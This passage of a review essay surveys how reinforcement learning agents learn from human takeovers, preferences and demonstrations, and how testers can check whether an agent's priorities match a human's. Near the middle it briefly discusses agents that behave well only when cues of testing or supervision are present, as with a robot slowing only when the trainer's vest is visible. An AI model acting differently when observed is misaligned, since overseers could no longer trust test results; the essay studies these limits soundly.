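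On the test roads, the guided agent crashed almost twice as often per trip as TD3 and more than twice as often as the human demonstrator. It got further on an average trip, with a return of 354 compared with 318, but not far enough to account for the extra crashes. A more likely explanation is that TD3's reward included a penalty for crashing, while the guided agent had to infer from takeovers that crashes were bad. The human also prevented many of the crashes that would have shown the agent what to avoid. In a single run that added the simulator's reward to the human's guidance, crashes fell to 0.77 per trip, but success also fell, to 76 per cent.

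The trainer's control device also affected the results. The agents in the table learned from people using a keyboard. An agent whose trainer used a gamepad completed 92 per cent of its trips, the highest rate of all, and crashed 1.31 times per trip. An agent whose trainer used a steering wheel completed 81 per cent and crashed 1.54 times per trip. The trainers presumably wanted the same careful driving with each device, so differences of this size suggest that the agents learned partly from the trainers' style of control.

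Comparisons between guided methods are less reliable than comparisons between fully automatic ones. HACO completed 83 per cent of trips in its original study, but only 36 per cent with a steering wheel and 14 per cent with a keyboard when Peng and colleagues ran it. They repeated the human experiments only a few times because people's time is limited. They also tested many saved versions of each agent and reported the best one, which tends to overstate how well a typical version performs.

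### Ratings by the trainers

Peng and colleagues also had five students, all with driving licences and video game experience, train agents with four methods in random order and rate each from 1 to 5. For "compliance", meaning how well the agent's behaviour matched the trainer's intentions, Proxy Value Propagation averaged 4.8. Intervention Weighted Regression, an imitation method that gives extra weight to takeovers, averaged 4.0, while HACO and another imitation method each averaged 3.0.

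Few studies of guided agents examine this question, and the gap between 4.8 and 3.0 is large even for five people. But the ratings mostly describe the experience of training the agent. The questionnaire described a good agent as one that drives as the trainer does "so that you don't even need to take over", and its example of a bad agent involved sudden, maddening behaviour. Proxy Value Propagation uses a policy without random variation, so the car drives more smoothly and is easier to supervise. A trainer can reasonably give such a car a high score without knowing what it will do alone on a new road, where the guided agents crashed about once per trip.

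The raters had also shaped the behaviour they were rating, on roads where they could take over at any time. They could easily notice if the car ignored their corrections, but would struggle to notice if it had learned a different rule that produced the same results on those roads.

### When the human does nothing

A guided agent acts without correction most of the time. In the keyboard experiments, people drove for 37 per cent of the steps and the agent drove for the rest. Peng and colleagues assume that when the human does not intervene, the agent's action matches what the human prefers.

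People can stay silent for reasons other than approval. They may not have noticed the problem, or may have noticed it too late. They may dislike an action but consider it too trivial to correct, or may be waiting to see whether the agent recovers. An instructor who lets the car pass a cyclist with a metre to spare may approve of the distance, or may not have noticed it because they were watching the traffic lights.

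Peng and colleagues prove a result that shows how much depends on the human's attention. Let κ be the chance that, at a given step, the agent does something undesirable and the human fails to intervene. Let ε be the chance that the human's own action is undesirable, and ψ the share of steps on which the human intervenes. Then the expected number of violations of the human's intentions during training, with later ones discounted, is at most

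(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ).

Suppose κ is 1 per cent, ε is 2 per cent, ψ is 37 per cent and γ is 0.99. The limit is then (0.01 + 0.0074) / 0.01 = 1.74 violations. As the agent improves and the human stops intervening, ψ falls towards zero and only κ contributes to the limit. If the human also becomes less attentive, as Marot and colleagues' account of the out-of-the-loop effect would predict, κ might rise to 3 per cent, which would raise the limit to 3. The limit applies only to the human and agent together, not to the agent driving alone.

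The Road Runner experiment shows how much missed problems can matter. Two of the researchers watched the game themselves, slowed down and with an obvious rule to enforce, and still mislabeled enough frames to badly affect the Blocker. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs people to stay attentive throughout, and that poor demonstrations damage learning.

A trainer could remove some of the ambiguity by pressing a "that was good" button or by reviewing a sample of unsupervised stretches afterwards. Both take more of the trainer's time, which takeover methods are supposed to save.

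### Extending one correction to what comes next

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to make each human takeover more useful. Their system predicts the car's path over the next second if it keeps doing what it is doing, and draws this path on the screen. The human can then see what the agent is about to do and take over before the danger arrives.

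Early takeovers create a problem for learning, however, because all the human's corrections then happen in safe places and the agent never learns what to do in dangerous ones. So the method copies each correction forward. If the human brakes when the agent wanted to accelerate, the system records that braking is better than accelerating in the present state and also in each of the next four predicted states. For each of these states, training reduces the loss

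−log σ(β log π(a_h | s) − β log π(a_n | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to an action, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, if the policy considers both actions equally likely, and falls as the human's action becomes more likely than the agent's. A second loss trains the policy to copy the human's actual driving.

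After 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes, the car completed 76 per cent of its test trips, compared with 46 per cent for Proxy Value Propagation at the same point. The human drove for 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900. The study had five participants, all students, and took place entirely in simulation. Its result tables give no crash counts for the test trips, which is a serious omission for a safety method, given how far success and crashes diverged in the earlier study.

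The method assumes that the human would make the same correction a moment later. This is plausible for a few tenths of a second but less so after that, because a driver who steers left around a cyclist soon has to steer right again. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, copying corrections four steps forward worked best. Two steps covered too few dangerous states, and longer horizons made performance worse because the copied corrections no longer fitted the situation. The agent thus learns that a correction applies a little further along the same path. Whether it also applies the correction to a different cyclist on a different street depends on how the network generalises.

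### Automating the intervention

Another way to save human time is to let software decide when the agent needs help. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that learned five physical tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A second learning agent, the scheduler, repeatedly chooses whether to let the learning policy continue, steer the gripper back to a point on a successful human demonstration, or run a programmed plan based on where the objects appear to be. The scheduler receives the task reward, minus a penalty for using either form of help. A person watches only as a safety backup.

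The scheduler could come to rely on the help and never detect that the policy has improved. To prevent this, the system periodically makes the policy act alone for a stretch of time. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, the system lengthens these stretches.

After training, the arm succeeded in 269 of 300 trials, compared with 251 for HIL-SERL, a method in which a human makes the corrections. Humans controlled the robot for 0.77 per cent of training steps, compared with 54 per cent under HIL-SERL. But the policy still had help for 56 per cent of the steps, almost all of it automatic. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, and its success rate when tested without help rose from zero to 88 per cent.

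Most of the human's knowledge now enters before training starts, through the demonstrations and the programmed plans. When Lin and colleagues removed the programmed plans, success on the two tasks they checked fell to zero. Programmed plans also make it easier to check what the agent learned, because engineers can read a program and compare it with what the experts wanted, which they cannot do with a person's reflexes. However, the scheduler calls for help when it predicts that help will improve the chance of completing the task, so an arm that completes the task in a way its trainers would dislike does not trigger a call. Because humans control so few steps, they also have fewer chances to show their disapproval.

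### Preferences with reasons

People don't explain why they intervened in any of these methods. In two studies from 2026, people did give reasons, but for their preferences between recorded clips rather than for takeovers. In the standard approach, a person watches two clips and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. If the totals are R_A and R_B, the model estimates the probability that the person prefers clip A as σ(R_A − R_B).

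When a person chooses between two clips, one path may be safer, shorter and smoother than the other, and the choice does not show which difference mattered. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let people tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot driving around obstacles and trained a reward model to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal features. The robot then learned from its ordinary task reward plus a weighted version of the learned human reward.

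The researchers compared this with regularisation, a simpler measure that penalises the reward model for large values and for sudden jumps from one step to the next. Comparisons between clips determine only each clip's total reward, so many sequences of step-by-step rewards fit them equally well, and regularisation favours the smooth ones. The table shows the results with a weight of 0.2 on the human reward. Clearance is the smallest distance to an obstacle, in the simulator's units. The last column shows how often three annotators preferred the robot's path when they did not know which policy had produced it.

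| Reward model trained on | Clearance | Success | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 1.78 | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 2.01 | 68% | 67% |
| Choices with regularisation | 2.05 | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons with regularisation | 2.18 | 73% | 80% |

Reasons helped much more than choices alone, but regularisation without reasons did as well or better on success and on the annotators' preferences. Reasons and regularisation were again close when the human reward had a weight of 0.1. Much of the benefit of reasons may therefore come from stabilising a reward model that had too little data, rather than from teaching it what people cared about. Clearance may be an exception. At both weights, it was highest when the model had both reasons and regularisation, as we would expect if "safe clearance" had conveyed a real priority. However, the differences are small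 compared with the variation between runs, so this is only weak evidence.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's reason for a preference to adjust the preference's label. The system first learns a simulator from old recordings of a racing game. A person plays in this simulator for a few minutes, and can drive onto the grass or hit other cars without doing damage. The person then compares pairs of clips and states whether safety was the reason for each choice. A preference for the first clip might ordinarily get a label of 0.75, but it gets a label of 1 if the person chose it because the second clip was unsafe.

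The reward model fits a label of 0.75 exactly when σ(R_A − R_B) = 0.75, which happens when the first clip's total reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. It can never exactly fit a label of 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the two totals. The human can therefore use the labels to indicate that leaving the road is worse than being slow, which plain choices do not express. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that such justifications can make the deployed car significantly safer, or make it prioritize the kind of safety the person named, sometimes reducing performance or other kinds of safety.

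A reason such as "unsafe" still applies to a whole clip. If a car brushes the grass while overtaking on a bend, the label does not show whether the grass, the speed or the overtaking made the clip unsafe. Finding out requires further comparisons in which these factors vary separately.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Experts who cannot explain a safety rule may still follow it whenever they perform the task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) starts from recordings of safe behaviour in a task where the agent can observe the reward but not the safety cost. But different sets of constraints can explain the same recordings. For example, an instructor who always passes cyclists slowly may be keeping a minimum distance, following a speed limit or both.

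Some earlier methods avoid choosing between explanations. They estimate the probability that each step belongs with the demonstrated ones, then multiply these probabilities over the whole trip. This makes the agent very cautious. If each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the product is 0.37, so by this estimate the trip is probably unsafe. The agent also has little incentive to return to safe behaviour after one unfamiliar step, because that step's low probability keeps the product low whatever the agent does next.

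The new method, SafeQIL, evaluates each step separately. In states that resemble the demonstrations, the agent learns from the ordinary task reward. In unfamiliar states, it receives a safety penalty instead, and the algorithm limits the value of its actions by comparing them with the closest demonstrated state. This gives the agent little reason to take a tempting but unfamiliar route, while still rewarding it for returning to familiar states. Papadopoulos and Vouros report that SafeQIL compares well with earlier algorithms on various benchmark tasks.

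SafeQIL does not try to recover the expert's constraints, so it produces no list of rules for the expert to check. It treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, which is a sensible default when mistakes can cause serious harm, but unfamiliar situations are not always dangerous. If all the demonstrations came from streets with painted cycle lanes, the car might avoid an empty street without paint as strongly as it avoids crowding a cyclist. The paint would then be a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right action in training but is not the expert's reason for it. Demonstrations on unpainted streets, with and without cyclists, would help the car distinguish missing paint from danger to cyclists.

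## What it means for an agent to have adopted a strategy

A hospital delivery robot is a simpler example of the problem with the painted cycle lanes. The hospital wants the robot to slow down near people, so a trainer follows it and takes over whenever it passes someone too fast. Corridor sensors switch on an amber light whenever people are near, and they never fail during training. Training could produce policy A, which slows for people, or policy B, which slows when the light is on. The two policies take the same action at every step of training, so they have the same return and the same number of violations.

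Suppose that in ordinary use the light is off in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a person, perhaps because a bulb has failed. If the hospital tests policy B on 300 random encounters, the chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. The hospital would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A robot that follows policy B and meets 200 people a day would speed past someone about every five days. But a tester who switches off the light and stands in the corridor can tell the policies apart in one encounter, because only policy A slows down.

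This test works because the tester already suspected the light. A policy that slows for upright shapes would also pass it, but would fail to slow for a patient who had fallen. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that if the input has n separate features, and each may or may not be a cause of the expert's actions, there are 2ⁿ candidate explanations. Ten features give 1,024, although the training data will rule out many.

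### Five claims

When people say that an agent has learned the strategy, they may be making any of five claims.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The agent gets the same results | Return and safety cost over many trips |
| It takes the same actions in the situations tested | Step-by-step comparison with the human's actions |
| It ranks outcomes as the human does | Its choices when the best outcome is unavailable, compared with the human's |
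| It responds to the features the human had in mind | Tests that change one feature and keep the others fixed |
| It keeps doing so after guidance ends and conditions change | Tests without the human, in new places and after further learning |

The claims are ordered roughly by how much they imply about situations nobody has observed. A stronger claim does not always entail the weaker ones, since a robot could rank outcomes correctly and still be too clumsy to get good results. An agent has adopted a strategy if it responds to the features the human had in mind and keeps doing so when the human is absent and conditions differ from training.

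### From results to priorities

Two robots can get the same results with different actions. One might slow down for each patient, while the other takes a longer route through an empty service corridor. If both deliver in six minutes without a violation, their return and safety cost are equal.

An agent can closely match an expert's actions in recorded situations but perform poorly when its own actions determine the situations it faces. De Haan and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with two policies that learned to drive in a video game by imitation. One received only overhead images, and the other also received the car's recent path. The second policy predicted the expert's recorded actions better, with an error score of 0.83 compared with 0.99. When it drove by itself, however, it covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied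 a lot, but de Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in Pong.

This is probably because drivers mostly continue what they are doing, so the car's recent motion predicts the expert's next action very well. Once the policy is driving, the recent motion results from its own actions, so it repeats its own mistakes. More recordings may not help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes such confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning, and gives a case in which copying part of the input solves the imitation problem exactly, however much data the agent has.

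An agent that acts perfectly may still have different priorities from the human's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car's return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, but a cautious person would rather stay parked. If the return for a crash were −100, the gamble's expected return would be −1, and staying parked would have the higher expected return, matching this person's preference. A safe trip is the best outcome under both rewards, so two agents, each well trained on one of them, would drive identically on a clear day but behave differently in fog if the only options were to park or take the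 gamble.

Muslimani and colleagues measure such agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Leaving aside ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs of outcomes that the reward and the human rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The safe trip, the gamble, staying parked and the crash make six pairs. The reward with a 50-point crash disagrees with the cautious person about one of them, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

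The coefficient describes the reward, but an agent may not learn everything in its reward. The coefficient also requires many human judgments. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used the coefficient to screen rewards for a racing game, found that it reliably predicted people's later preferences only above a certain number of comparisons. The project's main experiments collected ten comparisons a round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few.

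### From priorities to lasting reasons

A reward model can rank clips correctly while relying on the wrong feature. If the light is on in every clip that shows a person, a model that penalises speed near lights can rank all the clips as the trainer does. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes research on three robot tasks in which learned rewards relied on the wrong causes even after many comparisons. Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour in training, and which one the agent pursues may depend on chance. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), changing only the random seed could switch an agent from following an object's colour to following its shape.

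The strongest evidence that different policies can produce identical behaviour comes from a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) trained 100 neural networks on the same expert data, varying only the random seed. It then analysed the policies with a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely each transition is. This analysis showed that 82 of the policies behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. However, these policies differed in how strongly their outputs depended on inputs such as fuel and position.

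The researchers took five of these policies and increased the number of jobs. The table shows each policy's probability of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

None of the five policies could complete nine jobs, although an optimal policy can always complete ten. The experiment does not establish that the differences in sensitivity to fuel or position caused the failures. The networks had presumably never seen a sixth job, and they may simply have extrapolated differently. But no test on five jobs could have shown which policy would handle seven best.

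Ending guidance itself changes the agent's conditions. A robot could learn to slow down only when the trainer's yellow vest is in view, and it would then pass every test the trainer attended. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), written with language models in mind, proves more generally that if a system's behaviour can depend on cues that accompany testing, a finite test can at most narrow the system down to a class of policies that behave alike during the test. Further learning can also undo a strategy, as when Saunders and colleagues' Pong agents gradually forgot their penalties.

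No agent will keep to a strategy in every possible condition, so anyone who claims that a strategy will persist needs to specify the range of conditions they mean. For the hospital robot, the range might include other wards, night lighting and people in wheelchairs, but not a corridor full of smoke.

### Measuring the distance between paths

Research on robot navigation often measures how closely a robot's path matches a human's. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, trained a robot to patrol office hallways from a video a person filmed while walking. Karnan treats a close match between the two paths as verification that the robot learned the intended behaviour. The match is measured by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

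The learned policy had a distance of 0.783. A deliberately poor route that zigzagged towards the walls had a distance of 0.806, and a random policy that soon crashed had 1.192. Karnan measured the last two against a different reference path, produced by standard navigation software, so the similarity between 0.783 and 0.806 may be misleading. A policy that learned from the software's path had a distance of 0.665 from it. The zigzag route's distance from the same path was only about a fifth greater, so the measure hardly distinguishes a competent patrol from an obviously bad one.

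Other projects use the Fréchet distance, including *HALO* (2025), which learns rewards for robot navigation from human preferences. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. Unlike the Hausdorff distance, it depends on the order of the points. But the person and the dog may walk at any speed, so the Fréchet distance, like the Hausdorff distance, doesn't measure how fast the robot moved. A hospital robot that followed the trainer's exact path would get a perfect score of zero on both, even if it passed a patient at full speed.

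Comparing actions as well as positions would catch this mistake. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) uses two measures to do this. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses two sequences until they line up as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. The Wasserstein distance compares the overall distributions of states or actions. Both would show that the robot had not braked, but neither could distinguish policy A from policy B while the light was working.

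A robot that has adopted the strategy may also stray far from the demonstrated path for good reason, such as a person standing in the way. *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022) measures the Fréchet distance between the two paths only up to the point where the robot starts to deviate significantly. This makes the comparison fairer where the paths should agree, but it doesn't show whether the robot was right to deviate.

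### Safety and skill

An agent can be safe without having adopted anyone's strategy. A robot that stops whenever any object comes within five metres will not hurt patients, but it will also stop for laundry carts. A hospital might reasonably accept this if deliveries are not urgent.

An agent can also adopt an unsafe strategy. If the trainer takes blind corners at full speed, a robot that learns the trainer's real priorities will do the same. Evidence that an agent has adopted a strategy therefore supports a claim of safety only if there is separate evidence that the strategy is safe.

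A robot that fails to slow for a patient under a blanket may have learned to slow for a light rather than for people, or it may be trying to slow for people and failing to recognise one. These two causes need different repairs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates such cases by first testing agents where the intended goal and a proxy, such as the light, call for the same behaviour. An agent that does well there has the basic skills. The paper then tests whether the agent still pursues the proxy effectively where the two conflict. A robot that brakes smoothly for a light in an empty corridor, but not for a person in an unlit one, has probably learned the wrong cue.

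### Do reasons matter if the behaviour is right?

If the robot reliably slows near people, it may seem pointless to ask why. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) takes a similar position on language models that make moral decisions. It defines moral competence by the reliability of a system's behaviour, partly because the system's inner workings are inaccessible.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that a lookup table that gives "2" for "1+1" only simulates addition, while a calculator really adds, even though their outputs are the same. But it acknowledges having no criterion for telling real responsiveness to reasons from a sophisticated simulation. If the difference never showed in behaviour, a hospital would have no practical reason to care about it.

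A better reply is that knowing an agent's reason lets us predict its behaviour in untested cases. "Slows for people" and "slows for the light" fit the training record equally well, but they imply opposite behaviour in a corridor with a broken bulb. The lookup table and the calculator also give different results for a sum that is missing from the table. A robot with a camera will constantly receive images missing from any table, since even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions. The robot has to extend some rule to new images, and its reason, in this sense, is whatever feature the rule depends on, whether or not the robot understands anything.

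According to UAB Reporter (2026), philosophers and Google DeepMind researchers writing in *Nature* distinguish a language model's moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from its moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. They expect competence to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

This reply is convincing when an agent will meet conditions that its testers could not cover, but less so when they can check everything. If a taxi company will only ever need five jobs, Gross and colleagues' 82 policies are interchangeable, and the company can ignore what each one responds to. Hospitals have more reason to find out what a policy responds to, because they replace their lights and rearrange their wards.

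*Artificial Persons* (2026) suggests that if people can determine when an AI system is not acting from a given reason, they can also determine when it is. Ruling out a reason is easier than confirming one, however. A single failure to slow for someone in an unlit corridor can refute the claim that a robot slows for people, but a robot that does slow may be responding to upright shapes. Confidence that a robot is acting from a particular reason therefore has to build up as tests eliminate the alternatives.

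*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing people's reasons by increasing what they must give up to act on them. For example, a charity volunteer may only want to impress a date. If the date is assigned to work elsewhere and the volunteer stops coming, the motive becomes clear. A volunteer who continues may care about the charity, or may just be slow to change any habit. The test therefore also requires evidence that the person responds normally when morally neutral activities require giving up more.

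Mao and colleagues tried the idea on reinforcement learning agents in a simulated orchard. A tall agent could pick fruit for a short one, but this left it less time to collect its own. They trained three tall agents with different penalties for getting ahead of the short agent, then made helping harder by widening a desert between the two kinds of fruit. The agent with the largest penalty kept helping most, and the one with the smallest stopped. They had not tested morally neutral behaviour, so they drew no conclusion about the agents' motives, but they thought it unlikely that the agents would act differently if the short agent were absent.

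In a similar test for the hospital robot, the tester would make a delivery urgent and observe whether the robot still slowed near people. This could show how much weight slowing has against speed, but it could not distinguish policy A from policy B unless the tester also switched off the light.

Designers can instead write the reasons into the agent. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a shield that uses rules linking facts to duties. In its example, a delivery robot crossing a narrow bridge must wait if someone is on the bridge and must rescue anyone who is drowning. If it cannot do both, rescue takes priority. When the robot breaks a duty, a human judge tells it what it should have done and why, and the system updates its rules. Baum and colleagues have not yet evaluated the design, but it would let people read the robot's priorities directly and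 correct them.

The design assumes that the robot receives correct labels for facts such as "a person is on the bridge". In a real hospital, a neural network would probably have to produce the label "a person is near" from camera images. If that network had learned to detect the amber light instead of people, the robot would speed past a patient when the bulb failed, even though the written rule was what the trainer wanted.

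## Testing whether the agent's priorities match the human's

A hospital robot that detects people perfectly may still give less weight to keeping its distance than the hospital would. The hospital therefore needs to check the third of the five claims above, that the robot ranks outcomes as the human does.

Suppose a patient is standing in a corridor. The robot can go straight, which takes 4 steps and brings it close to the patient, or take a 6-step detour. Each step subtracts 1 point. The human's reward subtracts 10 points for a close pass, but the reward the robot learned subtracts only 3.

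| Route | Human's reward | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps with a close pass | −14 | −7 |
| 6-step detour | −6 | −6 |
| 9-step detour | −9 | −9 |

The 6-step detour scores better than going straight on under both rewards, so the robot does what the human wants. If building work lengthens the detour to 9 steps, the detour still scores better under the human's reward, but the robot now loses fewer points by going straight on. The hospital could discover this by asking a single question about the longer detour, but not by watching the robot take the shorter one, however many times it did so.

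### A driver's test

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues look for such questions systematically. They want a "driver's test", a short set of questions that a person could put to any agent, regardless of how it learned.

They first define what passing means. Let R be the human's reward, V*(s) the highest expected return that any policy could obtain from state s, and V^π(s) the return that the robot's policy π obtains from there. Both returns use the human's reward. The policy is ε-value aligned if

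V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

and exactly aligned if this holds with ε = 0. In the corridor with the 9-step detour, the robot gets −14 where −9 was possible, so it is aligned for ε = 5 but not for ε = 4.

The condition applies to every state, so a bad choice in a corridor the robot seldom enters violates it, however well the robot does elsewhere. But the definition covers only one environment at a time. In the environment with the 6-step detour, the robot is exactly aligned even though its penalty for a close pass is wrong. The definition also assumes the human's reward is correct, so checking it won't uncover a priority the human forgot to include.

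### Many rewards for one behaviour

To predict what the robot will do in untested states, Brown and colleagues assume that it is rational, meaning it always picks actions that maximise its return under some reward R′. Requiring R′ to equal R would be too strict a test, because a robot that loses 2 points for a step and 20 for a close pass would make the same choices as the human in every corridor. With the 6-step detour, any penalty above 2 points for a close pass produces the right behaviour.

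Infinitely many rewards can therefore explain the same behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that this ambiguity is harmless in applications where all the candidate rewards lead to the same result. It becomes a problem when people use an inferred reward in a new environment, as the longer detour illustrates. Demonstrations from several environments can narrow down the candidates.

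Testing whether the human's best policy is also optimal under the robot's reward is not enough to show that their priorities match. Brown and colleagues call the set of rewards that pass this test the consistent reward set. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, so a robot with this reward would pass the test but could follow any policy.

Ties cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a robot's reward subtracts 5 points for passing close to the patient. With the 9-step detour, the robot loses 9 points on either route, so the detour the human chose and the close pass are both optimal under this reward.

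Brown and colleagues therefore use a narrower aligned reward set, which contains only rewards whose optimal policies are all optimal under the human's reward too. This excludes the all-zero reward and the reward with the 5-point penalty.

Checking every optimal policy would be slow, but there is a shortcut if both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Here the features are the number of steps and the number of close passes. The human's weights are (−1, −10) and the robot's are (−1, −3). The long detour has feature counts (9, 0) and the direct route has (4, 1), so the difference is (5, −1). Multiplying this by each set of weights gives the advantage of the detour:

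human: 5 × (−1) + (−1) × (−10) = 5

robot: 5 × (−1) + (−1) × (−3) = −2

The robot passes only if its result is strictly greater than zero. The 3-point robot fails, and so do the all-zero reward and the 5-point penalty, which both give exactly zero. The full test has one such inequality for each pairing of a best action with a worse one in each state, though many are redundant.

A robot that satisfies all the inequalities is exactly aligned in that environment. But an aligned robot can still fail the test if the human considers several actions equally good. It might always choose one of these actions, but fail because it ranks another of them too low.

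### Questions that can prove alignment

Brown and colleagues prove that four kinds of question are enough for an efficient test if the robot is rational and shares the human's features. The table shows how many questions each kind requires, where k is the number of features and d is the largest number of different states that can follow an action.

| What the robot can report | Questions needed |
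|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a given state | At most k |
| The values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | Few, since random questions narrow the possible weights exponentially fast |

In the corridor, the tester could ask for the robot's reward on an empty tile and on a tile beside the patient. The answers, −1 and −4, show that the robot's price for a close pass is 3. Values also reveal the reward, because

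R′(s) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and γ is the discount factor. Each preference between trajectories provides an inequality like the one for the two routes. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two preferences were enough to verify any rational robot. One showed that it would rather reach the goal than wander, and the other that it would rather walk on the ground than in the water.

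The test's biggest assumption, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot and the human share the same features. These features can be complicated, and can even come from a neural network. But if the robot's "close pass" feature actually detects the amber light, the robot's weights could match the human's perfectly and the robot could still be unsafe. The test measures how much weight the robot gives to a feature, so the tester has to establish separately what the feature detects.

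*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which people's demonstrations hardly show some of the features that matter. The robot detects these features, describes them in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that cover them. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the human's reward significantly better than asking at random. It may help a person and a robot agree on features before a test, but the robot can only ask about features it already represents.

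### Agents that can only act

Many trained agents can't be tested with any of these four kinds of question. A policy network outputs actions, not reward weights. A value network doesn't always help either. Proxy Value Propagation, the takeover method described earlier, trains its network so that the value of an action is close to γ times the best value in the next state. If a tester put those values into the formula above, the computed reward would be near zero for most steps, however well the car drove.

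Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester knows nothing else about a policy, no finite number of observed actions can establish that it is exactly aligned. For example, a robot that mistakenly goes straight on instead of taking a detour one time in 100 could still take the detour in every test at that junction, however many tests there are. A tester who could read the policy's action probabilities could verify exact alignment by checking every state, but a robot with a camera has too many states for that.

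The remaining option is to choose revealing states and accept some risk of error. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in random grid worlds:

- The first selects critical states, where the best action is much better than the average one.
- The second selects the states behind the non-redundant inequalities.
- The third finds the trajectories that would best teach the human's reward to a learner, then asks what the robot would do at each point along them.

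The third method was the most accurate and only occasionally passed a misaligned agent. The second needed fewer questions but passed misaligned agents more often. Critical states produced the longest tests, which grew with the size of the grid even when the reward was no more complicated. These comparisons used agents that were optimal for some simple reward. A neural network that has learned imperfectly can make mistakes that are not optimal for any simple reward, in states that none of the three methods would select.

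### Tests based on human preferences

The methods so far require the human to write down a reward. For people who can't, Brown and colleagues generate the test from preferences instead. In a driving simulator, a program asks a person to choose one trajectory from each of several pairs and estimates the person's reward weights from the choices. It then discards questions where the two trajectories' estimated values differ by less than ε, and questions whose answers follow from the answers to others. The remaining questions form the test, and an agent passes if it makes all the same choices as the person.

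With a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. Accuracy barely improved beyond 50 answers. However, a candidate counted as truly aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a much larger set of similar questions. The experiment therefore shows that a short questionnaire can predict the results of a long one, but not that it can predict how a car drives.

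In a pilot study with real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the method reached 72 per cent accuracy at the best setting of ε. They had aimed for roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned candidates, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. They decided which candidates were aligned by watching one optimal trajectory for each and judging whether it looked reasonable. Brown and colleagues call this procedure "unjustified", because a reward can produce a reasonable trajectory and still be wrong in states that the trajectory never reaches. The pilot is therefore very weak evidence that the method works with people. In addition, the candidates in both experiments were reward functions rather than policies trained under human guidance.

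### Two purpose-built environments

Brown and colleagues also prove that observing a rational robot's complete policy in two specially built environments is enough to verify that it is ε-value aligned in every environment with the same states and the same human reward. This includes environments the robot has never encountered, and the actions, their effects and the starting points may all differ.

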